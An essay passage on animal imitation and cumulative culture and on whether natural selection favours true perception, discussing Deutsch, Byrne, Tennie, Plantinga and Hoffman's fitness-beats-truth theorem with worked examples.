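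On balance, the fifth experiment shows error elimination applied to a belief, which is more than Popper allowed in his remark about perishing believers. It doesn't yet show that the chimpanzee was criticising an explanation, because an animal that had learned to disregard certain sounds after certain sights would have behaved the same way. Even if the chimpanzee was criticising an explanation, it didn't have to guess a better one, because the experimenter supplied one with the stone.

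An experiment could separate the two answers by testing whether the chimpanzee's reason for distrusting one clue carries over to another. Suppose a chimpanzee has learned that boxes containing food tend to rattle and be heavy. The experimenter shows it a hollow lid with a stone inside and lets it hear the lid rattle, but never lets it lift the lid. The experimenter then puts the lid on one of two boxes. The chimpanzee is allowed to lift both boxes but not shake them, and the box with the stone in its lid is slightly heavier.

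A chimpanzee that has learned only to ignore that lid's rattle should still prefer the heavier box, but one that understands why the rattle was misleading should see that the stone also explains the extra weight, and should stop preferring that box on the first trial. If the experimenter takes the stone out in full view before closing the lid, and the box is still heavier, the chimpanzee should trust the weight again.

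A further experiment would test whether chimpanzees look for such faults themselves. The chimpanzee would first learn that the lids never contain food. The experimenter would then close the lids out of its sight and let it open them before choosing a box. A chimpanzee that was only hunting for food would have no reason to open a lid. A chimpanzee would be checking its own evidence if it opened the lid of a heavy box but left the lid alone when it had watched the food go in.

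## Copying others and building on what they learned

The experimenters in Uganda showed each chimpanzee what it needed to see, such as the stone that could have made the rattle. A young animal that watches its mother feed gets no such help and has to decide for itself which parts of her behaviour are worth copying.

Suppose a mother picks up a flat stone in her left hand, turns her back to the wind and hits a nut four times. Her child could copy the left hand, the flat stone, the four blows or only the idea of hitting a nut with something hard. All of these fit what the child saw, and so do endless others. Looking more closely doesn't help the child choose between them, because every detail is one more thing the child might copy.

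Blackmore (2018), in *Gene and Meme*, describes a comparison by the anthropologist Dan Sperber that shows how people usually get round this. If people copy a random scribble in a chain, each working from the previous copy, the drawing degenerates. If the first drawing is a slightly wonky five-pointed star, later copies drift back towards the familiar shape, because people who recognise a star already have an idea of what the drawing is meant to be and leave out the wobbles. A copier watching an unfamiliar skill also needs some idea of what it is looking at, and the dispute about apes and people is largely over where that idea comes from.

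### Splitting an action into familiar parts

The psychologist Richard Byrne, who has studied how mountain gorillas eat, worked out how an animal could copy a complicated skill without knowing what any step is for. He calls this *behaviour parsing*, and *Imitation as behaviour parsing* (2003) describes the model as purely mechanistic. The watching animal first splits the movements it sees into elements it can already perform, such as pulling or folding. It then compares many sequences and looks for regularities in their order.

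Imagine a young ape that watches its mother eat a prickly plant on three occasions:

- pull, strip, fold, eat
- pull, strip, strip, strip, fold, eat
- pull, scratch, strip, strip, fold, eat

Eating marks the end of each sequence. Pulling, stripping and folding always come before it in the same order, so the young ape keeps them. Scratching appears only once, so the young ape leaves it out. The mother sometimes repeats the stripping, which marks it as a repeatable unit. Interruptions also help the young ape identify units, because an animal tends to stop between units and to restart a unit if disturbed halfway through.

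The young ape ends up with a usable but incomplete recipe. It knows that its mother may strip the plant once or three times, but it doesn't learn from the sequences that she stops when the prickles are gone.

Parsing requires many clear views of the same task. A young gorilla gets them by sitting beside its mother while she eats, but an ape in a laboratory may see only a few demonstrations. This could be why apes so often fail to imitate there. Byrne and Anne Russon argued in 1998 that great apes copy the organisation of a skill but seldom the exact movements. The gorillas Byrne watched used much the same sequence of steps for each kind of plant, but differed in their grips and in which hand did what.

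This evidence has since weakened. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* points out that gorillas that had never seen anyone prepare nettles later came up with similar methods on their own. If gorillas arrive at similar methods because their hands and the nettles are similar, the shared order isn't evidence of copying. The behaviour of Russon's orangutans is harder to explain without copying. They lived at a centre that was returning them to the wild, and they copied people sawing wood and washing clothes, which orangutans are unlikely to invent on their own.

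### Copying with and without a purpose in mind

Deutsch uses Byrne's model to explain how apes can have memes (ideas or behaviours that pass from one individual to another) without understanding them. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in *The Evolution of Creativity*, he compares apes to parrots. An ape avoids the endless ambiguity about what an action could mean because it already knows, without being able to say so, a single meaning for each action it can copy. It then relates the actions to one another "by statistical analysis", without finding out how each one helps the next.

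Deutsch pointed out in his 1994 essay *The Evolution of Culture* that nobody can read an idea off another person's brain, and that two brains probably don't store the same idea in the same form. A learner has only other people's behaviour as a clue to their ideas, and that clue is ambiguous. On Deutsch's account, people face this ambiguity in full because they can acquire ideas that nothing in their genes prepared them for.

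In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) describes someone who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. A watcher who guesses that the aim is to make a fire can tell, perhaps after a single viewing, that the dryness of the kindling matters and its colour doesn't. A watcher that relies on statistics would have to see fires made with kindling of many colours to learn this. Deutsch adds that adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses is not enough, because someone must first come up with the right guess. He says no living ape can imitate new behaviour of this complexity, and he thinks human creativity first evolved for copying memes.

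Some findings about apes fit this account well. Apes that have learned the command "do this" will copy gestures they have not seen in training, but often roughly. An ape that sees someone cover both ears may cover only one. *Great ape gestures* suggests that the demonstration only prompts a gesture the ape already had but no longer used.

Other cases fit less well. A wild chimpanzee with hands crippled by a snare used a liana, a climbing plant, to scratch himself, and able-bodied chimpanzees began to do the same. *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual* argues that choosing from a stock of known actions isn't enough to explain this. Deutsch could reply that the chimpanzees already knew how to hold a liana and how to rub an itch, and that only the combination was new.

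*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment that is harder for him to explain. Chimpanzees watched a person turn on a light in an odd way, for instance with a foot. They copied the method only if the person's hands had been free. A person whose hands are full has an obvious reason to use a foot, and that reason doesn't apply to a chimpanzee with empty hands. Human children show the same pattern. The chimpanzees may not have thought about the person's reasons, but if they gave each action one fixed meaning, they should have responded the same way whether the person's hands were free or full.

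### Steps that do nothing

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where a partition blocked it from reaching the reward, and then got the reward by putting the stick through an opening at the front. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children tended to copy the whole routine. When the box was transparent and the partition was visible, the chimpanzees mostly left out the useless step, but the children kept doing it.

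Psychologists call this over-imitation. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, compared children with human-raised apes, which should be the best imitators among apes. These apes could copy familiar actions and the use of familiar tools, but he lists imitating new actions on objects and new ways to use tools among the abilities that may be unique to humans.

Horner and Whiten's result seems to reverse Deutsch's contrast, because the chimpanzees behaved as if they knew what the stick was for, while the children copied without that understanding. But there may be a simpler explanation for the chimpanzees' behavior, which is that once they could see the food, they went for the opening that led to it.

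A follower of Deutsch could say that the children were also guessing a purpose, but their guess was about the adult rather than the box. An adult who deliberately pokes a hole in the top of a box presumably has a reason, and the child may think the poke is a rule of the game or part of the proper way to open such boxes. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test if the theory can also explain the opposite result, with children skipping the step because they understood the box.

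The experiment with the light suggests a test that the theory could fail. The demonstrator could have an obvious reason for the first poke that has nothing to do with opening the box, such as pushing a dead leaf out of the hole, and the leaf would be gone when the child's turn came. Children who guess at purposes should then leave out the poke, while children who copy everything should keep it. I expect the result would favor Deutsch, because children already ignore the odd way of turning on a light when the demonstrator's hands are full.

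Over-imitation does count against his stronger claim, that nobody can imitate complex new behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. A child who copies every step learns the useful ones along with the useless ones. An apprentice to the Korean potters no doubt knew that the kiln hardened the clay, but he could have followed a rule about moisture all his life without knowing what it contributed. When nobody can tell which steps matter, copying all of them is a good policy. Blackmore suggests that over-imitation may have given memes an advantage in our species that they lack among other apes.

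### Reinvention that looks like copying

Claudio Tennie, who works on apes and early prehistory at the University of Tübingen, thinks that apes copy even less than Deutsch supposes. On his view, each species has a "zone of latent solutions", the skills that its members can work out individually under the right conditions. A young chimpanzee living among chimpanzees that crack nuts learns from them where the nuts are and that stones are worth picking up, then works out for itself how to crack a nut. Every chimpanzee in the group ends up with the same skill, though none has copied the method from another.

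His supporters point to captive apes that invented nut-cracking, algae-scooping and the gorillas' technique for handling nettles without any relevant experience. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* lists further cases, including five chimpanzees that each worked alone on a task that required modifying a tool. They invented part of the sequence but not all of it. In a group without a trained demonstrator, some chimpanzees eventually discovered the whole sequence, so the failure of the five is only weak evidence of what the species can do.

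Researchers still dispute whether chimpanzees need to learn nut-cracking from others. Neadle, Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, say that very few experiments have examined whether individual learning could be enough. In one that did, researchers gave nuts and stones to wild chimpanzees that had never cracked a nut. Roughly 20 animals made about 100 visits over more than a year, and none of them learned, though they may not have wanted the nuts. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes a young chimpanzee that made nut-cracking movements while it watched an older one crack nuts. It had neither hammer nor nut, so it must have been attending to the movements themselves.

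### Skills that nobody in the group invented

Two experiments from March 2024 tested Tennie's view more directly. In each, the animals failed to solve a puzzle by themselves, and researchers then added a trained animal for the others to watch.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole in the drawer and push the drawer shut. The box then released peanuts. About 75 balls lay nearby at all times.

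In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a box with sugar water under a lid. A bee could turn the lid by pushing a red tab, but only after pushing a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward. The team's earlier box needed only one push, and in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) found that some bees opened it without a demonstrator.

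| | Chimpanzees | Bumblebees |
|---|---|---|
| Tested without a demonstrator | 66 animals in two groups | Three colonies |
| Time with the closed box | Three months | 36 hours (two colonies) or 72 hours (one) |
| Solved it | None | None |
| Demonstration | One trained female per group, 39 two-hour sessions | One trained bee per observer, up to 13.3 hours |
| Learned from it | 14 of the other 64 | 5 of 15 |

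The chimpanzees had tried to get the peanuts out of the box. Each group once broke the lid off and ate them, and cameras recorded many other attempts, although most of the recordings were later stolen. After the trained females began using the box, the skill spread from chimpanzees to those that had watched them. A statistical model in which the chimpanzees learned without watching one another received 0.6 per cent of the total support among the models compared.

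Watching was not enough by itself. Renate saw 406 successes and never managed one, while Rachel saw nine before her first and went on to operate the box 926 times.

Tennie could object that three months of failure doesn't prove that no chimpanzee could ever invent the skill alone. That is true, and no experiment could fully meet the objection. But these animals learned within 78 hours of demonstrations what they had failed to learn in those three months, so it is a strain to say they reinvented it. Byrne's model describes what happened better. Chimpanzees can already pick up balls, pull, push and put things in holes. These chimpanzees lacked the order of the steps, and they had dozens of chances to see it. They could have learned it without understanding the drawer, so Deutsch can accept the results too.

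The bees were harder to teach. The researchers could not train a demonstrator to push the blue tab until they put a temporary reward under it, and training took about two days. Without a demonstrator, one bee pushed a blue tab all the way once but got no further. Reward learning would predict this, because the blue tab can gain value only from what follows it, and no bee ever reached the sugar.

The five observers that learned may have got round this by following their demonstrators. All five had a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, while none of the five observers whose demonstrators made two separate pushes succeeded. A split like that would turn up about 8 per cent of the time even if the technique made no difference. The successful observers also spent about 35 seconds per session close behind a demonstrator at work, compared with 16 for the others,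 a difference that just missed statistical significance. A bee could learn the path to the sugar by following another bee, without understanding why the tabs matter.

The skill passes the test of novelty because it was new to each bee or chimpanzee that learned it by observation, but it fails the test of source because a demonstrator had it first. The demonstrators hadn't created it either, since people designed the boxes and rewarded the right movements until a few animals could perform them. The experiments show that animals can learn from each other a skill that no member of their group had found, which many researchers had thought only humans could do. They don't show that a population of bees or chimpanzees can build up such a skill without human help.

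### Orcas on the beach

Stranding themselves to catch seals may be a skill of this sort that orcas use in the wild. They ride a wave onto the beach, seize a pup and wriggle back into the water. If they make a mistake, they could get stuck on the beach and die. Biologists have watched them do this at Península Valdés in Argentina and at the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean.

In the thread under *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a defender of the post guessed that the cause was something in the orcas' gene pool. Even after a reader replied with evidence of teaching in just two pods, the defender said that a genetic program can write data and read them later, as video game enemies do. That would be true of any learning, and it doesn't explain where the data came from, which was the point at issue.

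The reader's evidence isn't conclusive either, because neighbouring orcas are often relatives and could share genes as well as habits. Separating the two would require swapping calves between populations, which nobody can do with orcas. Aisner and Terkel did a similar swap with black rats in Israel. Rats in the pine forests around Jerusalem get at pine seeds by stripping the scales from a cone in a spiral, starting at the base. Rats from elsewhere don't learn this from closed cones, even when hungry. When the researchers swapped pups between skilled and unskilled mothers, whether a pup learned the skill depended on the mother that raised it, not the one that gave birth to it.

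The pups may not have copied her movements at all. Rats could also learn to strip cones if the researchers gave them one that was almost bare, then one with a few more rows of scales, and so on up to a closed cone. Terkel thought that pups learn in much the same way, by stealing half-stripped cones from their mothers. The mother's work makes the pup's task easier, but the first rat to strip a whole cone must have learned without that help.

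### Accumulation without a limit

Researchers call culture cumulative when successive learners improve a skill. The strictest definition also requires that none of them could have invented the result alone. Human technology clearly qualifies, but milder cases occur in animals. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque named Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream and wiping off the sand. Bridges and colleagues report that within ten years the macaques were washing potatoes in the sea between bites, possibly for the salt, and that by the 1980s some had started digging pools in secluded spots where others could not steal from them.

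Researchers had pairs of homing pigeons fly home repeatedly from an unfamiliar place and regularly replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer. These changing pairs found efficient routes faster than fixed pairs or single birds. Each pigeon only had to fly with a partner, not imitate a complicated action, and the newcomers introduced new variations.

In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued from cases like these that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to humans, and that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. Animal traditions improve for a while and then stop improving. Morgan and Feldman proposed that human traditions can keep developing because people can put together long sequences of goals and sub-goals, so their traditions aren't limited to a fixed set of subjects.

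The pigeons stop improving their route once it is a straight line, because there is nothing left to improve. The immune system and the walking robot reach the same limit. Morgan and Feldman are close to Deutsch on this point, though they reach it by comparing cultures rather than through an argument about universality. Their claim is also compatible with a view Deutsch rejects, that animals create knowledge and even add to it, but only within a narrow range.

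### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, explains the gap between people and animals by how much learning each generation loses. Pope (2023) makes this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which disputes a forecast about AI. He says that animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only genetic changes, so what they learned is lost when they die, whereas people pass on a fraction of what they learn.

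He estimates that a brain making two small changes per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion of them, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes shared knowledge, culture still changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. This figure assumes that one change in a brain is worth at least one generation of selection. That assumption favors the brain, since many of its changes leave nothing of lasting use, and selection tests a whole population at once.

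One critic replied that the premise is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on a good deal outside their genes, through teaching, hormones in the womb, helpful microbes and structures such as beaver dams. This is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved repeatedly, and it would be odd if such an enormous gain had gone unused. The critic proposes instead that our ancestors could already pass on plenty, and that the decisive change came when ideas began to spread faster than they died out.

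With a threshold like that, a small difference in how often a trick is passed on can have a large effect. If 100 individuals know a trick and each passes it on to 0.9 others on average, about 35 know it ten generations later. If each passes it on to 1.1 others, about 259 do. The bumblebees are also well below the threshold because their colony, except for the young queens, dies at the end of the season, and the foragers' skills are lost.

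A commenter on the reply defended a weaker version of Pope's claim. A beaver benefits from its parents' dam, but beavers don't build better dams with each generation. On this version, animals mostly lose the chance to improve on what their parents learned. The rats, macaques and pigeons fit it reasonably well, though the macaques are a partial exception.

Neither side needs a new kind of mind to explain why human knowledge began to grow so quickly. Slightly better copying, or slightly more to copy, might have been enough. Deutsch would object that spreading an idea is different from thinking of one, and that even a population in which every trick spreads perfectly won't progress unless someone thinks of a better one.

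## Whether natural selection favours true beliefs

To improve a technique, a person or animal needs some way to tell that the new version is better. Both judge this with senses and brains that evolved by natural selection. Selection favours traits that increase reproduction, so it favours true beliefs only where they help an animal leave descendants.

True beliefs don't always help an animal survive. Suppose that one rustle in twenty comes from a predator, that running away reduces an animal's fitness by 1 unit, and that staying put when a predator is there reduces it by 100. Over twenty rustles, an animal that always runs loses 20 units and one that never runs loses 100. If the first animal runs because it believes each time that a predator is there, it is wrong nineteen times out of twenty and still does better than the second. But it could also run because it believes, correctly, that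 there might be a predator. Both beliefs lead to the same behaviour, so the animal's survival doesn't reveal which one it had.

Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection favours true beliefs. *Fusions of Consciousness* quotes Jerry Fodor, who saw nothing in science to suggest that cognition has any proper function except forming true beliefs. It also quotes Patricia Churchland, who thought a brain's main job is to get the body parts where they should be.

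### Plantinga's argument

In 1993 the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga used Churchland's kind of reasoning to attack the combination of evolution and naturalism, which he defined as the view that there is no God or anything like God. He argued that beliefs affect survival only through behaviour, and that many combinations of belief and desire produce the same behaviour. He imagined a prehistoric man, Paul, who survives by running away from a tiger. Paul may run because he wants to be eaten but thinks this tiger is unlikely to eat him, so he goes to find a better one. Or he may think the tiger is a cuddly cat and that the best way to pet it is to run away from it.

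Plantinga called our faculties reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. He concluded that, given naturalism and evolution, the probability that they are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. He argued that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution therefore has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two. He called the worry about reliability "Darwin's Doubt", after an 1881 letter in which Darwin asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

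Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied in 1998 that selection can only choose among variants that arise. Plantinga would have to show that minds full of useful false beliefs had arisen and did as well as minds with true ones. Paul's case suggests that this is hard to show, because with his odd desire he would need another odd belief to save him from each cliff and river he meets. Even to escape the tiger, he has to be right about where it is and which way leads away from it.

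Fitelson and Sober also thought the conclusion was too strong. Even if the argument undermined the claim that 90 per cent of our beliefs are true, it might not undermine the claim that a fair minority are, and scientists already allow for unreliable faculties. They added that believers in God have the same problem, because believers rely on their own minds when they judge that an honest God designed those minds.

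Plantinga answered that if each belief had only about an even chance of being true, a set of 1,000 would almost never contain 750 true ones. That is correct if the beliefs are independent, like coin tosses. But beliefs that come from the same pair of eyes are not independent. If the eyes work well, most of the beliefs they produce about nearby objects will be true, and if they work badly, most may be false.

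### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has tried to use mathematics instead of imagined cases like Paul's. He compares perception to a computer desktop. In an essay for Edge, he pointed out that the icons' colours, shapes and positions don't depict what is inside the computer, and that the desktop is useful because it hides the circuits and voltages. On his view, even space and time may be features of our perception rather than of the world.

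*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) defends this view with a theorem. In its model, two animals take turns choosing territories. Each territory gives them a sensation that several states of the world could cause. Both animals know how common each state is, how likely it is to cause each sensation, and how much fitness it provides.

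The animals differ in how they use this knowledge. The "truth" animal identifies the most probable state behind each sensation and compares the fitness of those states. The "fitness-only" animal averages the fitness of every state that could be behind each sensation, weighted by probability, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

The paper illustrates the difference with three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 units of fitness. The best food is rare. If we call the two possible sensations smells, the probabilities are as follows.

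| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First smell | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Second smell | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

The truth animal takes the first smell to mean the food worth 4 and the second to mean the food worth 3, so it chooses the first and gets 5 units on average. The fitness-only animal chooses the second and gets 6.6 on average, because the second smell is more likely to come from the rare food.

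The fitness-only animal picks the highest average by definition, so its first choice can never have a lower average than the truth animal's. It gains an advantage whenever the two have different favourites. The theorem states that, over all possible fitness functions and all possible frequencies of world states, the probability that the fitness-only animal drives the other to extinction is at least

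(n − 3)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of different sensations. This comes to one half for five sensations and 98 per cent for 101.

The result is much less surprising than the paper's title. The fitness-only animal still has information about the world, since it uses the probability of every state, while the truth animal discards all but one. When the grass rustles, the truth animal would conclude that the noise was the wind, stay where it was and eventually be eaten. An animal that gives the wind a probability of 95 per cent and a predator 5 per cent would run, and its view of the situation is more accurate.

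Hoffman's group would say that it gave the animals this knowledge only for the sake of argument. The published paper's abstract starts from an assumption the group rejects, that perception involves inference to states of an objective world. But the theorem counts only against inference that stops at a single best guess, and someone who thinks perception is truthful needn't accept that restriction.

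The formula also depends on what "all possible fitness functions" includes. A 2017 draft of the proof treats every pairing of the animals' favourites as equally likely when counting the cases in which they match. It also allows fitness to jump arbitrarily from one state of the world to the next. In nature, two ponds with nearly the same amount of water are usually worth nearly the same to an animal. If each sensation covers only a narrow range of similar states, the most probable state is worth about as much as the average, and the two animals will often choose alike.

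### The right amount of water

The theorem compares two ways of using the same sensations. Earlier simulations by Hoffman and his colleagues compared animals with different sensations, and these make a better case for his view. They rely on the fact that more of a resource isn't always better for an animal, which can drown in too much water as well as die of thirst.

Suppose ponds come in six depths, all equally common, and an animal looking for a drink gains 0, 4, 10, 10, 4 and 0 units from depths 1 to 6. It always chooses between two ponds, and its eyes can sort ponds into only two kinds. One animal sees whether a pond is good (depths 3 and 4) or bad (the rest). Another sees whether a pond is shallow (depths 1 to 3) or deep (depths 4 to 6).

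For the second animal, both kinds of pond are worth 14/3 units on average, so its eyesight doesn't help and it averages about 4.7. The first animal finds at least one good pond in five out of nine choices and gets 10 units. Otherwise it must take a bad pond, worth 2 on average. Its overall average is 10 × 5/9 + 2 × 4/9, or about 6.4, so it does better than the second animal even though only the second can tell a puddle from a lake.

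In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez rebuilt Hoffman's model and found the same pattern with four kinds of sensation. His example is a banana that goes from green to yellow to black and is best in the middle. The best system that kept the colours in order scored 0.479, compared with 0.675 for the best system that ignored the order. Part of this gap comes from the model's rule that the animal always chooses the highest-ranked sensation, so an animal that keeps the colours in order has to prefer black bananas to many better ones. A real animal could learn to prefer the middle of the range.

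In a criticism posted by Leiter Reports (2019), the philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that the winner in these contests also perceives something truly, namely payoffs. The animal that sees ponds as good or bad is right about which ones are good for drinking. Hoffman replied in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) that perceptions don't represent fitness truly either and are only good enough to beat competitors. Yet he and Prakash had conceded in *Objects of consciousness* (2014) that perceptions carry genuine information about fitness, which can count as an aspect of objective reality. Given that concession, the dispute is about which truths an animal perceives.

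### When needs change

Now suppose the animal sometimes needs to cross a pond instead of drinking from it. It earns 10 units by wading through a pond of depth 1 to 3, and nothing from a deeper one. Half of the good drinking ponds are crossable, and so are half of the bad ones, so the animal that sees only whether a pond is good or bad for drinking has to guess which ones it can cross. The table gives the average gain per choice for these two animals and for two others with sharper eyes.

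| What the animal can see | Drinking | Crossing | Both needs equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad for drinking | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Less or more water | 4.7 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Low, middling or high | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| The exact depth | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

The first animal, which sees good and bad, has now fallen behind the second, though it would still be ahead if crossing made up less than about 42 per cent of the choices. The third animal differs from the first only in dividing bad ponds into low and high, so it is as good at drinking and much better at crossing. The vision scientist Barton Anderson similarly pointed out in 2015 that an animal that perceives only that its water level is wrong can't tell whether it needs more or less.

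Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem covers changing needs, because both animals face the same fitness function at any given moment. That is true if the animals can work out new averages for each new need, but not for an animal whose eyes already fail to distinguish puddles from lakes.

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues simulated evolution to test how having many needs affects perception. Each of 1,000 animals saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as one of two colours, and made 100 choices per generation. Animals that gained more left more offspring, and how they saw the amounts occasionally mutated. Berke and colleagues called an animal's perception veridical if one colour covered the smaller amounts and the other the larger ones. Only about 1 per cent of the possible colourings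 do this, so veridical perception was unlikely to arise by chance.

After 1,500 generations, veridical perception was the most common type in 8 per cent of the simulations with one payoff function, 12 per cent with five and 97 per cent with 2,000. Few animals have 2,000 needs, but a second set of simulations, with only two needs, showed that the difference between the payoffs also matters. Veridical perception prevailed in about 10 per cent of these simulations when the payoffs were nearly identical, 91 per cent when they overlapped by half and 100 per cent when they hardly overlapped.

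These results depend on the assumption that an animal's perception doesn't change with its needs. Berke and colleagues defend it with visual illusions, which persist even when people know they are illusions, but they admit that it is controversial. If the animal at the pond could see "good for drinking" when thirsty and "good for crossing" when it had to cross, two sensations at a time would earn it 7.0, slightly more than the third animal gets with three. But to switch like this, its eyes would have to respond differently to shallow and deep water, so it would still take in information about depth, even if it never experienced it as depth.

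Martínez reaches a similar conclusion by asking where the brain combines the relevant information. In Hoffman's model, a single cue such as colour determines what the animal should do. Martínez considers an animal, based loosely on a bark beetle, that has two possible responses, each best in a different context. The part of the brain that sorts the cue has no access to the context, so it can't sort by usefulness. The animal does best if that part passes on information about the cue itself and a later stage combines it with the context.

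In another reply, *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci et al. extend the point to changing environments, where they suggest that seemingly useless information raises fitness up to a point. A further reply, *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a paper on bees and bats, argues that vision needs true internal models of space. A bee uses the same layout of objects to reach flowers and to get home, so a model that suited only one journey would soon mislead it.

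### Which distinctions selection keeps

In 2012 Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh saw no principled reason why having more needs should make an animal's perception truer, but they left the question open until someone developed detailed mathematical models. Dalla Riva provided one in March 2026 in *Between Interface and Truth*. He proves that if an animal has one fixed way of perceiving and many tasks, selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions its tasks require, as far as its capacity allows. His model gives Hoffman's result when there is a single task and the result of Berke and colleagues when there are many.

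Dalla Riva measures how much it matters to tell two states of the world apart by

σ²(w₁, w₂) = average of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

where f(w) is the value of state w for a task, and the average runs over all the tasks, weighted by their importance. For an animal that only drinks, the shallowest and deepest ponds are both worth 0, so σ² is 0 and it loses nothing by seeing them as the same. If crossing matters equally, the difference in value is 0 for drinking and 10 for crossing, and σ² rises to 50. Depths 1 and 2 differ by 4 for drinking and 0 for crossing, which gives only 8. An animal with limited eyesight should therefore merge depths 1 and 2 long before it merges a puddle with a lake.

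Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, checked every possible case in an even smaller world of four equally likely states. One way of grouping the states keeps one bit of information and solves a task perfectly, while another keeps 1.5 bits on average but gets only 75 per cent right, because it merges two states that need different answers. But adding distinctions to an existing grouping never lowered the best possible score. In 135 such comparisons, the finer grouping scored higher in 90 and the same in 45.

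That holds only if making distinctions takes no energy, but brains and eyes use energy. At the pond, the animal that sees the exact depth has three more sensations than the one that sees low, middling and high, and gains about 0.36 units more per choice. If each extra sensation uses more than 0.12 units per choice, the animal with the coarser view does better overall. So Hoffman is right that selection can favour hiding part of the world, but these results don't support his further claim that selection makes perception generally untrue.

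### From ponds to physics

Dalla Riva's theorem supports truthful perception only where the truth affected an animal's success. Animals can evolve to miss any other distinction without becoming less successful. Quasars, Deutsch's example, didn't affect our ancestors' success, so even perfectly reliable perception of ponds and predators wouldn't show that human minds are suited to physics. It wouldn't show that they are unsuited either, since an ability that evolved for one purpose can turn out to serve another.

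The simulations are also too simple to settle Hoffman's claim about space and time. Berke and colleagues assume that the amounts of the resource have a real order and ask whether perception preserves it. An animal that passes their test can tell less from more, but this ability falls far short of seeing the world as it is.

Unreliable perception wouldn't show that people can't correct their mistakes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. The animal that sees ponds only as good or bad could make a similar correction. If it kept finding that it could wade through some bad ponds but not others, it might guess that "bad" covers two kinds of pond and test the guess with a stick, without any improvement in its eyesight. Neither Hoffman's theorem nor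 the replies to it address whether any animal could come up with such a guess.

Plantinga could object that people read the ruler with the same faculties that the illusion fooled. But fallible methods can correct one another if they tend to make different mistakes. If three independent methods are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority answer is right about 78 per cent of the time. The gain disappears if all three always make the same mistakes, so an error built into every human mind would be harder to find.

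People can still correct a mistake that everyone's senses share, though it is harder. The Earth seems to everyone to stand still, so asking more witnesses would only have confirmed the mistake. Astronomers corrected it by guessing that the Earth moves and working out what else they should see if it did.

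## What human reasoning evolved to do, and how far it is from optimal

Natural selection must have favored some ability that also turned out to be useful for astronomy, since being right about the planets gave our ancestors no reproductive advantage. Researchers disagree about what that ability was. The closer it was to creating knowledge, the less room a designer may have to improve on human reasoning.

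### Minds for copying

Deutsch thinks that selection favored faithful copying. Our ancestors were making campfires and clothes before modern humans appeared, and since he thinks that copying such skills takes creativity, he infers that those ancestors were already creative. In Sana's interview *The beginning of infinity*, he said the same of *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, which would make creativity hundreds of thousands of years old, and perhaps as much as two million. Yet technology barely changed for most of that time.

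Deutsch argues that if people had commonly used their creativity for anything besides copying, some of them would have improved a tool by accident, and each improvement would have made others possible. But progress was so slow that a typical generation got nothing from it. He concludes that the brain evolved to preserve what earlier generations knew, and that the benefits of innovation had little or no influence on its evolution.

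Deutsch argues that these people created so little, despite being creative, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. Traditions last longer when people copy them exactly, so the ones that survived were those that discouraged changes. Children were inventive enough to learn a language by guessing, but adults used rewards and punishments to make them afraid of anything new. Deutsch thinks this must have worked better than the torture and burning of later centuries, which dealt only with the few who had escaped such training.

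Toolmakers did produce stone handaxes for more than a million years with only modest changes. But we can't tell from handaxes how their makers treated children, and anthropologists who have lived with hunter-gatherers often describe parents who rarely punish. Small populations could also explain the stasis without any oppression, because a band of a few dozen people can lose a skill when the only person who has mastered it dies. Deutsch answers that population has never been the biggest factor, and compares ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time. But Athens had writing, sea trade and far more people than any Stone Age band.

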